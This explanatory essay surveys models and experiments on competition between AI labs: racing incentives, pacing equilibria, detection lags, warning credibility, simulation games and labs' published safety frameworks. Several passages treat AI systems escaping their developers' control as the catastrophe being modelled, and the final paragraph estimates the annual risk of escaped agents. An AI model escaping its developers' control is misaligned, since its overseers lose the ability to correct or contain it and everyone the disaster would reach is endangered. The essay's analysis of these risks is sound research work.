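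*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks, divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Below a critical market size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they expect to lose but still race "because other firms are racing," as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works.

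In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads them to put less into safety and more into speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, extra resources can make AGI safer, because firms put some of them into safety. Past a critical number of firms, the effect reverses. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms. Bueno de Mesquita also suggests that firms may sincerely want regulation out of self-interest, since a common rule would relieve the pressure to keep up with competitors.

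Adding competitors raises the danger in some models but not in others. *Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same three economists, studies a contest in which nobody knows how much activity would trigger the disaster. In its model, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. The most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of activity can last. The claim that more labs mean more risk therefore depends on how the danger arises, and is less secure than the claim that competition creates risk.

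*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players who each decide whether to deploy an AGI that is safe with probability *π*. Deploying costs *I*, the first to deploy takes a prize *V*, and each player loses *D* in a disaster. Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region".

- Deploying first is worth *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*.
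- Letting the rival deploy is worth −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The disaster appears in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison, and a player deploys whenever *πV* is greater than *I*. Suppose *π* is one half, *I* is 10 and *D* is 200. Each player will then rush to deploy for any prize above 20, even though deploying has a positive expected value only for prizes above 220. If the disaster becomes twice as bad, the upper threshold rises to 420 and the lower one stays at 20, so the suicide region widens and no player is deterred.

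The size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision to race, but its probability does, because a player who causes a disaster does not collect the prize. If *π* falls from one half to one tenth, the lowest prize worth racing for rises from 20 to 100. Tan argues that "warning shots", disasters short of an existential one, would fail to slow the race. But by Tan's own formula, a warning that badly shook both players' confidence in controlling AGI would slow it somewhat, unless the prize were enormous.

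Fear of disaster can even speed a lab up. If a lab believes its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5, deploying first also reduces the expected harm from disaster by 200 × 0.1 = 20. Tan calls this the saviour premium. Here it is twice the cost of deploying, so the lab would go ahead even if the prize were worth nothing. The premium grows with *D*, so the labs that most fear a disaster have the most reason to hurry. Tan finds versions of this argument in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI. A lab that really is safer does some good by winning, provided it doesn't lose its safety advantage by rushing. But rival labs can all believe they are the safest, even though at most one of them is.

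The disaster cancels out of the decision in Tan's model only because each player expects its rival to deploy if it waits. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* instead compares building AGI with a world in which nobody builds it. If the rival has paused, building is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, where *p* is the chance of disaster, *W* the value of winning and *D* the harm from a disaster. Pausing too is worth 0, so it is the better choice when *p* is above *W* / (*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10 per cent if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the labs are in an assurance game, and the hard part is checking that the other side has stopped.

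The threshold would be 50 per cent for someone who thought winning was as good as the disaster was bad. One reader of the post pointed out that this view might not be so strange, because a leader could hope that a superintelligent AI would save him from dying of old age.

In a model from RAND, an American research organisation, cooperation can also be stable if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the model describes players deciding whether to begin a race, while those in the suicide region are already racing. The distinction is fair, but a race that has begun can still stop if each side believes the other would stop too. Whether the size of the disaster deters a lab therefore depends on what it expects its rivals to do while it waits.

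### Two pressures that multiply

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons why labs race and estimates the strength of each. In its model, three labs go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of new AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A slower lab has more time for safety research, which lowers the hazard (the rate at which a disaster occurs if it has not happened yet). It is also exposed to that hazard for longer, but in the main scenario the extra safety knowledge matters more.

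Each lab keeps delaying until another month would remove too little hazard to be worthwhile. Gan calls the minimum reduction a lab requires its hurdle. Under a common rule that limited all three labs at once, the hurdle would be 0.25 per cent a month, the rate at which the labs discount future profits. A racing lab's hurdle is 33 times as high, for two reasons.

**The contest for the prize** increases what a lab loses with each month of delay. In the model, a lab has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize if it is level with its two rivals, and a 55 per cent chance if it is a year ahead of both. At the margin, the contest adds 2.5 percentage points a month to what a lab gains by hurrying, bringing the total gain to 2.75 per cent a month.

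**The hazard externality** arises because a lab's speed endangers the future profits of all three labs, but the lab counts only its own. The lab will therefore accept a month's delay only if it removes three times as much hazard as would otherwise be required, which raises the hurdle from 2.75 to about 8.3 per cent a month.

The externality multiplies the effect of the contest, so the two together have a far larger effect than either alone. The table shows each case, and the 37-month figure is calculated from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

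| Pressures on each lab | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on capabilities | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality (racing) | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest alone | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality alone | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which pressure one removes first, the contest or the externality. Moving from racing to a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers it from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the improvement. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65 per cent to the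 contest. Neither order is correct, since the racing outcome needs both pressures.

The 75 per cent is an assumption in the scenario, not an estimate of the real risk. Gan took both it and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities, then made the contest decisive enough to produce that choice. The model therefore calculates what could explain such a fast race and how much a common rule would slow it, but does not predict that labs will race this fast.

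When Gan starts instead from a 25 per cent risk under racing, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. The contest then accounts for 69 per cent of the improvement if removed first, 20 per cent if removed second and 44 per cent on average. Below a starting risk of about 12 per cent, discounting and the externality alone would push labs past the assumed speed, so the contest is not needed to explain it. Gan notes that AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys, though the questions were broader than what a full-speed takeoff would do.

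A common rule that slowed the takeoff to 69 months would be extremely strict. The best rule that delayed the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months would allow 7.7 per cent of computing power for capabilities and leave a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe. Even the stricter rule maximises only the labs' combined payoff, which excludes what customers would lose by waiting and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

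Gan's labs also race harder when there are more of them. Two labs would use 11 per cent of their computing power for capabilities and face a 53 per cent risk. Four would use the maximum of 95 per cent and face an 81 per cent risk.

### Slowing down alone, or publishing everything

If one of Gan's three labs slows down alone, its rivals slow only a little. The table compares the risk in that case with the risk if every lab adopted the same limit.

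| Share that one lab spends on capabilities | Rivals' response | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all adopt its limit | Part of the common rule's benefit it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. Most of that drop comes from the careful lab's own work becoming safe. If its rivals had stayed at 50 per cent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 per cent.

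A lab that holds back alone finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of the prize drops from a third to about 1 per cent. Gan's payoff formula shows how strong the temptation to race is. If a lab's business is worth 1 without the prize, and the prize is worth 3, each lab expects 0.48 when all three race and 1.59 when all follow the common rule. A lab that breaks the rule and returns to 50 per cent while the others keep to it expects 2.24, and a lab that holds back alone expects 0.38. These payoffs rank in the same order as those in the prisoner's dilemma. A lab can therefore have good reason to support a common rule and still not to follow one alone.

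Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments by one firm. They told UChicago Harris that if a company could convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down in response, which can leave everyone better off. Gan finds that rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of the business, but by speeding up if it is smaller. In Gan's main scenario the two effects cancel out, and rivals respond only to a large act of restraint. Gan also assumes that labs fix their pace for the whole takeoff. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model firms that choose how fast to advance, and find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing.

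Gan's most surprising result is that open source would slow labs to the pace of the common rule without anyone forcing them. The paper uses "open source" to mean that every lab publishes its findings about capabilities at once. All the labs then advance together, so none can get ahead and the contest disappears. The externality disappears too, because a lab's research now changes everyone's arrival date and everyone's hazard in the same proportion. Each lab therefore weighs the benefit of speed against the danger as the industry as a whole would.

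Real open-source releases would not have this effect. Labs usually publish after a delay, which preserves a head start, and they keep some research to themselves. Foreign rivals can also use what labs publish. The hazard in Gan's model is AI systems escaping their developers' control, so the model leaves out the harm people could cause with published findings.

### How much depends on the assumptions

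Most of these models assume that the winner takes most of the prize, that safety costs speed, and that a disaster strikes everyone.

The size of the winner's share strongly affects how hard labs race. When Gan makes the contest half as decisive, labs spend 8 per cent of their computing power on capabilities instead of 50, and the risk falls from 75 to 49 per cent. Customers who readily switch to a later model could make the contest less decisive. In Tan's model, the prize must be split much more evenly. In the example where a disaster means a loss of 200, the suicide region disappears only if the loser gets about 48 per cent of the prize.

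Labs could also agree to share the prize. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), labs promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing then hurts less, as it would if the labs felt less enmity. If two labs with an enmity of 1 pledge half the prize to causes whose success they regard as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls to 0.625. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with all capabilities known, that would cut the risk from 67 to 49 per cent. Bova and colleagues suggest the pledge should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no lab gives up anything alone. They recognise that a lab powerful enough to win might also be powerful enough to break its promise.

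*Information Hazards in AI Races* treats a trade-off between safety and performance as inherent in such races. Safety that customers will pay for is a partial exception. Even a small trade-off can create a collective-action problem in the models. In the short races modelled by Han and colleagues, labs face this problem at any risk between about 1 and 67 per cent even if careless labs are only 1 per cent faster, because the slightest lead wins the whole prize.

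That sudden jump from nothing to everything is a weakness of the simpler models. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post, argues that the simplest results about racing on safety come from unrealistic assumptions like this one, and that relaxing them makes the incentives less bleak. Gan avoids the jump by letting a head start improve a lab's chances gradually, and still gets a race. The jump may affect how severe the race is, but a race can occur without it.

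Making safety work cheaper or more plentiful may reduce risk less than one would hope, because labs may respond by speeding up. If every lab in Gan's model has to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, racing labs raise the share they devote to capabilities from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving less for customers. The risk falls only to 54 per cent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety work would lower it to 4.1 per cent. Gan expects the safety audits in the White House Accord of September 2026 to run into the same problem.

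Fear fails to slow labs down mainly because of the assumption that a disaster would strike everyone, including labs that hold back. Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that refrains from attacking can expect to survive. A more destructive war then makes a first strike less attractive, because the country can expect to avoid the destruction by holding back. Similarly, a lab that expected an accident to ruin only the lab that caused it would have good reason to wait. A shared disaster need not kill anyone. Bova and colleagues give the example of an accident that leads governments to ban the technology altogether, which would hurt careful and careless labs alike.

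Competition may even make firms too slow when they can learn from one another's mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that firms sometimes delay entering a market so that others will do the risky experimenting, and that premature deployment becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike. A lab may therefore let a competitor go first with a product that could embarrass it, while still hurrying to build a system that could harm everyone.

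## Can rivals hold back without an outside enforcer?

In many of the models described so far, each lab chooses its pace once and sticks to it, but real labs can watch one another and change course. If lab A slows down in March and lab B does not, A can speed up again in April. If B expects this, it has less to gain by not slowing down. Rivals might therefore restrain each other without an outside enforcer, meaning a government or some other body that can punish a lab for going too fast.

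In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh worked out when rivals can keep holding back without an outside enforcer. They wrote the paper after Amodei called in September 2026 for pacing, or limiting the speed of capability development so that safety work can keep up.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

In the model, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the more capable firm sets the frontier. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

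There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, both firms face the same hazard, *λ*, and a disaster would permanently end profits for both. Pausing does not remove the hazard immediately, because existing models stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

A firm advancing at full speed raises its own profit at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. If both race, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

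Suppose that *α* is 0.20 a year and *β* is 0.10, so profits grow by about 10 per cent a year when both firms race. The discount rate is 0.15, safety advances at half the top speed (*g* = 0.5), and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The firms start level, exactly on the threshold. The value of each course to a firm, in years of its current profit, is then:

- 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 1 / (0.15 − 0.05) = 10 if both pace at the speed of safety forever
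- 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*) = 1 / (0.05 + *λ*) if both race forever

Racing makes profits grow twice as fast as pacing does but exposes them to the hazard. The two are equally good at a hazard of 0.05 a year, roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year. Above that, both firms gain from pacing.

Below that hazard level, both firms would rather race. At a hazard of 0.04, racing is worth 11.1 to each firm, and each can guarantee itself at least that much by racing, whatever its rival does. An agreement to pace forever therefore could not last. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, perpetual racing is the only possible outcome, even when they can use threats and promises.

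The public would see this case differently, since a hazard of 0.04 means a 33 per cent chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and they note that firms that also cared about harm to others would pace more readily. At low hazards, then, the two firms have no collective-action problem with each other, but they impose an externality on everyone else. Mutual restraint won't fix that because neither firm wants to hold back.

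### When both racing and pacing can last

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no firm can gain by changing only its own. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem gives the equilibria when firms respond only to current capabilities and the current threshold, so they don't punish rivals for past behavior. If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, they use an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the growing hazard.

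| Effective hazard | In the example | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.05 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs, inclusive | 0.05 to 0.10 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 0.10 | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 0.08, each firm gets 10 if both pace, meaning they advance only as fast as safety does, and 7.7 if both race. If A paces while B races, B's models become the frontier and the hazard is still 0.08. A's profits stop growing and its position is worth 4.3, so A does better to race against a rival that will race regardless.

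A firm that is already ahead has a better case for slowing down, because it controls the frontier until its rival catches up. If the rival were too far behind ever to catch up, pacing alone would be worth 1 / (*r* + *β* − *gα*), or 6.7 in the example. That is still less than 7.7, so the leader races too. The margin can be small, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, where a leader with a slight head start gets 0.3396 by pacing until its rival draws level and then racing, and 0.3448 by racing throughout.

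When the hazard is above 0.10, racing is worth less than 6.7 and a leader would rather pace for a while, even against a rival that never slows down, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in an assurance game. This middle region has width (1 − *g*)*β*, so it is wider when each firm's progress takes more business from its rival.

Pacing also depends on how far ahead of safety the firms already are. With a hazard of 0.08, two firms that are level with each other would pause for up to about 2.3 years while safety caught up. If the wait would be longer, the lost growth and the continuing danger outweigh the benefit, and they keep racing. In the example, racing firms pull away from safety at the same speed at which a pause would close the gap, so after 2.3 years of racing they are too far ahead for a pause to be worthwhile. Even at a hazard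 of 0.12, where pacing is the only equilibrium, they reach that point after 3.9 years. A high hazard therefore does not guarantee that a race already well under way will end.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety advanced at 0.8 of the top speed instead of 0.5, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 0.02 and 0.04, and a hazard of 0.08 would be well above both, where only pacing survives. This is more encouraging than Gan's model, in which racing labs respond to extra safety work by speeding up. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances without any effort or spending by the firms, so their model leaves out the temptation to let someone else do the research. They also find that when the hazard rises steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances at almost the top speed.

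### Threats and turns

Firms that remember the past can use a grim trigger strategy, in which both pace until either one departs from pacing, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this strategy sustains pacing whenever, at every later level of capability, both firms value pacing at least as much as a race. Because racing is itself an equilibrium, each firm can believe that the other would carry out the threat to race, and no outsider has to enforce it.

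The firms in the basic model see each other's progress perfectly, but under such an arrangement between real labs, a mistaken report of cheating could start a race that neither lab wanted. The labs would presumably want a milder threat, such as a temporary return to full speed, though that would deter cheating less.

Memory can also support cooperation that benefits the firms at everyone else's expense. Under some conditions, both firms earn more by taking turns at risky development than by staying on the threshold together. This requires profits to grow faster than the discount rate and the hazard combined, which they do not in the example above.

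### Models that nobody outside has seen

Labs build and use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. In their setup, a model earns money and creates danger only once its firm deploys it, and the rival doesn't see it until then.

A firm can therefore race in secret. If the lag is two years, it builds a lead equal to one year's progress at full speed before its rival can react. The rival then races too but never closes the gap, and in the example the cheat's profits stay about 11 per cent higher than in an even race until a disaster occurs. The table shows the longest lag at which the pacing arrangement still holds, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formula.

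| Hazard a year | Value of joint racing | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 11.1 | Pacing cannot last |
| 0.055 | 9.5 | 1.0 year |
| 0.06 | 9.1 | 2.1 years |
| 0.08 | 7.7 | 8.2 years |
| 0.12 | 5.9 | Any lag |

These lags seem long because profits in the example grow slowly. If every rate were ten times as high, as might happen if AI began to speed up its own development, the 2.1-year lag would shrink to 11 weeks.

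When firms take too long to discover what their rivals are doing, both still prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each does better by cheating, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies that label to the labs in general, but in this model it fits only when the hazard is moderate and the detection lag is too long.

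An evaluator embedded in a lab could shorten the lag by reporting on models before their release. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to this kind of openness. Such openness would make pacing possible in more cases but would not ensure it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium whatever the length of the lag.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached a more pessimistic conclusion about openness, using a model in which teams choose a level of safety only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond when it sees its rival speed up, and the rival knows this.

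### How much trust is enough?

Rivals' confidence in each other matters as well as the speed of detection. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model in which a firm that stops cannot start again, also varies how confident each firm is that its rival is rational. When that confidence is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race to ruin. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

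Better monitoring can do harm at that middling level. Clark (2026) highlights the passage explaining why in *Import AI 468*, his newsletter on AI research. If firm A would know within a week that firm B had stopped, A loses little by continuing for that week to make sure. B can reason the same way, and then neither stops first. Slower monitoring makes waiting more dangerous, so each has more reason to stop unconditionally. As monitoring improves further, the problem disappears because a firm that stops can count on a prompt response.

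A modest improvement in transparency could therefore be worse than none, at least where stopping is permanent. The risk is probably smaller if labs slow down gradually and can speed up again, as in the later model.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states directly and finds a similar middle case, in which both prefer a mutual pause but each fears that the other will exploit it. When the two are nearly level, a race is more often the only stable outcome.

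### Warnings that rivals do not believe

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that both firms know the hazard. Real labs would have to learn about it, often from private tests of their own models. A lab that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate the hazard, since a high hazard makes the rival more willing to do so.

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 conference paper, studies this problem by modeling two labs, each with a private system that warns of danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

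The first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis is the tendency of something to stay in its old state after conditions have changed. Each lab will act only when the risk is very high, because it fears losing its place in the race. As a result, the labs fail to act together even after a compelling warning.

The second result is that a lab revealing only its most alarming evidence can make its rival trust all of its evidence less. Suppose B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of imminent danger, and A would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real. If A would raise a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time, its warning should raise B's estimate to 67 per cent. If B suspects that A would raise a false alarm half the time to gain an advantage, the same warning should raise B's estimate to only 17 per cent.

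The model implies that a warning is most credible when the rival will soon be able to verify it, because a lab is less tempted to bluff if the other lab will soon run the same test. A lab that is far ahead may therefore be the first to see the danger and the least able to convince anyone of it. It would do better to share its test methods, and perhaps give its rivals' researchers access to its AI model, before there is anything to warn about.

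Rivals would not have to take one lab's word for a visible accident. Tan doubts that such warning shots would slow a race, unless one were severe enough to lead to liability rules or an agreement to share the winnings.

### A race between paid participants

Whether one rival's restraint leads another to hold back depends partly on how people behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. They analysed data from 338 participants.

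In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a company forward one step and an unsafe one moved it one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned more points right away, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

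A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, but a loser was never at risk of one. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and expected players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. They added the 10 per cent group later, and from the second round on it did not differ significantly from the other two either.

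The rules may help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. The table shows a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race against a rival who always played safe.

| Maximum risk | Always safe | Unsafe once | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

One unsafe round was enough to win the whole prize, and it carried only a ninth of the maximum risk. Playing unsafe occasionally brought a good return in every group, although doing so in every round was a very poor strategy in the 90 per cent group.

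After their main hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. Most clearly, players tended to copy their rival's last move. When a player was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who started with an unsafe choice were also more likely to make unsafe choices later.

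The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, rests on weaker evidence. When both players had just played safe, each step behind was associated with 34 per cent higher odds of an unsafe choice. But this estimate was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The claim is therefore a hypothesis that still needs testing in a further experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han say that these patterns are exploratory and do not establish causes.

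They nevertheless recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure. Such policies may well be wise, but the experiment did not vary that pressure. Every participant had a rival and the same prize, so they could not be compared with people who developed the technology alone or competed for a smaller prize.

### When the risk is private

A player who chose safety in this experiment might lose the prize to the rival, but the rival's recklessness could not destroy the careful player's earnings. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ruins both firms, and a firm that slows down alone when the two are level at the start gets no protection.

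This difference could bias the results in either direction. If the risk had been shared, participants would have gained less from their own caution, so they might have raced even more. But they would also have had more reason to encourage their rival to be careful, and some would have hesitated to endanger another person's money. When Gross and colleagues gave groups a shared loss and no private way out, most cooperated, but these groups had no prize for finishing first.

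For firms that share a risk, the most useful evidence is that participants tended to respond to a rival's move with one of the same kind. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. If executives behave like the participants, they will tend to match a rival's move, whether it is safe or unsafe. The experiment does not show how much danger it would take for real firms to start to pace. Its players also saw each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk after every round, while labs often have to guess.

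Executives differ from the participants in other ways. Their decisions take months, and they cannot walk away after nine rounds with a small payment.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent.

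A model that chose unsafe development about as often as people did not necessarily play like them. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 per cent of the time, but none of the factors the researchers tested strongly predicted its choices. The rival's last move was the best predictor for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, while GPT-5-nano responded mainly to its position in the race and two of the Gemini models mainly to the maximum risk. The researchers also sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while just three accounted for 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's races.

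Some models may not have understood the game. In the main test of understanding, Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. This shows that a model can make plausible moves without keeping track of the race, although it does not show that the newer models had the same problem. The researchers also found that renaming the two options with neutral letters could change how a model played.

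The study extended the game to races of three to five players and found no consistent effect of group size. Under the ordinary instructions, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When the instructions described a company head with a strong appetite for risk, the order reversed, to 63 per cent when leading and 50 per cent when last. The model's tendency to play unsafe more often when behind therefore depended on the wording of the prompt.

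The results from Pham and colleagues matter more for anyone who plans to simulate an AI race with language models, because the choice of model could change the conclusion. They add little to what is known about how executives would behave, and Pham and colleagues do not treat the models as substitutes for people.

### Forty-three simulated races

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game in which people act as governments and technology companies during the development of extremely powerful AI. It is much less controlled than the paid experiment, but the players face dangers that spread beyond whoever caused them. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe what the game's three senior facilitators learned from 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

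Companies usually ended up racing one another. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Players found it difficult to cooperate and usually managed it only when a government nationalised companies or formed partnerships with them. Even after agreeing to slow down and concentrate on safety, players had trouble trusting one another and often deceived one another.

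This is evidence against relying on rivals to restrain each other, but it is not very strong. It consists of the facilitators' recollections, which an independent specialist drew out with structured questions, rather than a count of what happened in each game. The facilitators also help run the game, whose stated purposes include raising awareness of catastrophic risk, and its rules start the players in race-like conditions. The players could cooperate, but the game did not test whether they would have raced in a different setting.

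Some details fit the models better than the main result does. Several teams often reached the most powerful form of AI at about the same time, which casts some doubt on the assumption that a single winner takes nearly everything. When one bloc did pull ahead, the losing side often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. A lead that provokes an attack is worth less than the models assume, and a leader who expected one would have another reason to hold back.

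Theft of AI models and technical secrets was one of the most common events in the games. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, spying shortens the time before a rival discovers hidden progress, which ought to make secret racing less attractive. But a rival that steals the model itself also catches up, and may be able to race faster than before.

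## What do the labs' own safety measures leave unsolved?

Real labs do not have to guess everything about one another. Most frontier labs have published a safety framework, a document in which a company sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. (METR is a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.)

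OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets a High and a Critical capability threshold for each of three dangers: cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research, and help with biological and chemical weapons. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and until OpenAI has specified them, it promises to "halt further development".

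OpenAI tests each new frontier model before release to see which thresholds it has crossed. A group of company leaders reviews the results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can make it without the group. A board committee oversees the process. Outside experts may give opinions but cannot block a release.

A company that makes a safety promise also judges whether it has kept it, and can change the terms. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists nine editions since September 2023. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to prevent model theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. Revisions can be sensible, since nobody knew in 2023 what the models of 2026 would be like, but they mean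 that a rival who reads a lab's safety framework learns only what the lab currently intends.

### When a rival is less careful

The three largest labs with published frameworks leave themselves different ways to respond if a competitor releases a model with poor safeguards that can help people make pathogens.

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area only after rigorously confirming what the competitor did and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI introduced it.

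When deciding whether the risk from its own model is acceptable, Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do and how well their developers safeguard them, according to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). If similar models have few safeguards, the company reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. The framework has no separate clause for this case. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

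Anthropic promises some protections whatever its competitors do, including its existing safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. Its promises to delay a model are narrower and cover only "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay such a model until it has a strong safety case. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. Neither promise applies when the race is close and one serious competitor lacks strong safety measures.

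| Lab | What it may do if a rival is less careful | Limits it sets itself |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Require weaker safeguards in that area | No meaningful rise in overall risk, a public announcement, and safeguards still stronger than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind | Treat the rival's weak safeguards as a reason to accept more risk from its own release | Its own judgement of what risk is acceptable |
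| Anthropic | Continue with highly capable models without the safety case it recommends for the whole industry | Its minimum protections, and a statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The argument that one more unguarded model adds little risk is reasonable for some dangers, since a poisoner who can already get what he needs from one chatbot gains little from a second. But it fails for the danger of AI agents escaping from their developers. If each careless lab has an independent 5 per cent chance a year of letting an agent escape, a second careless lab raises the annual risk from 5 per cent to 9.75 per cent, adding nearly as much as the first.

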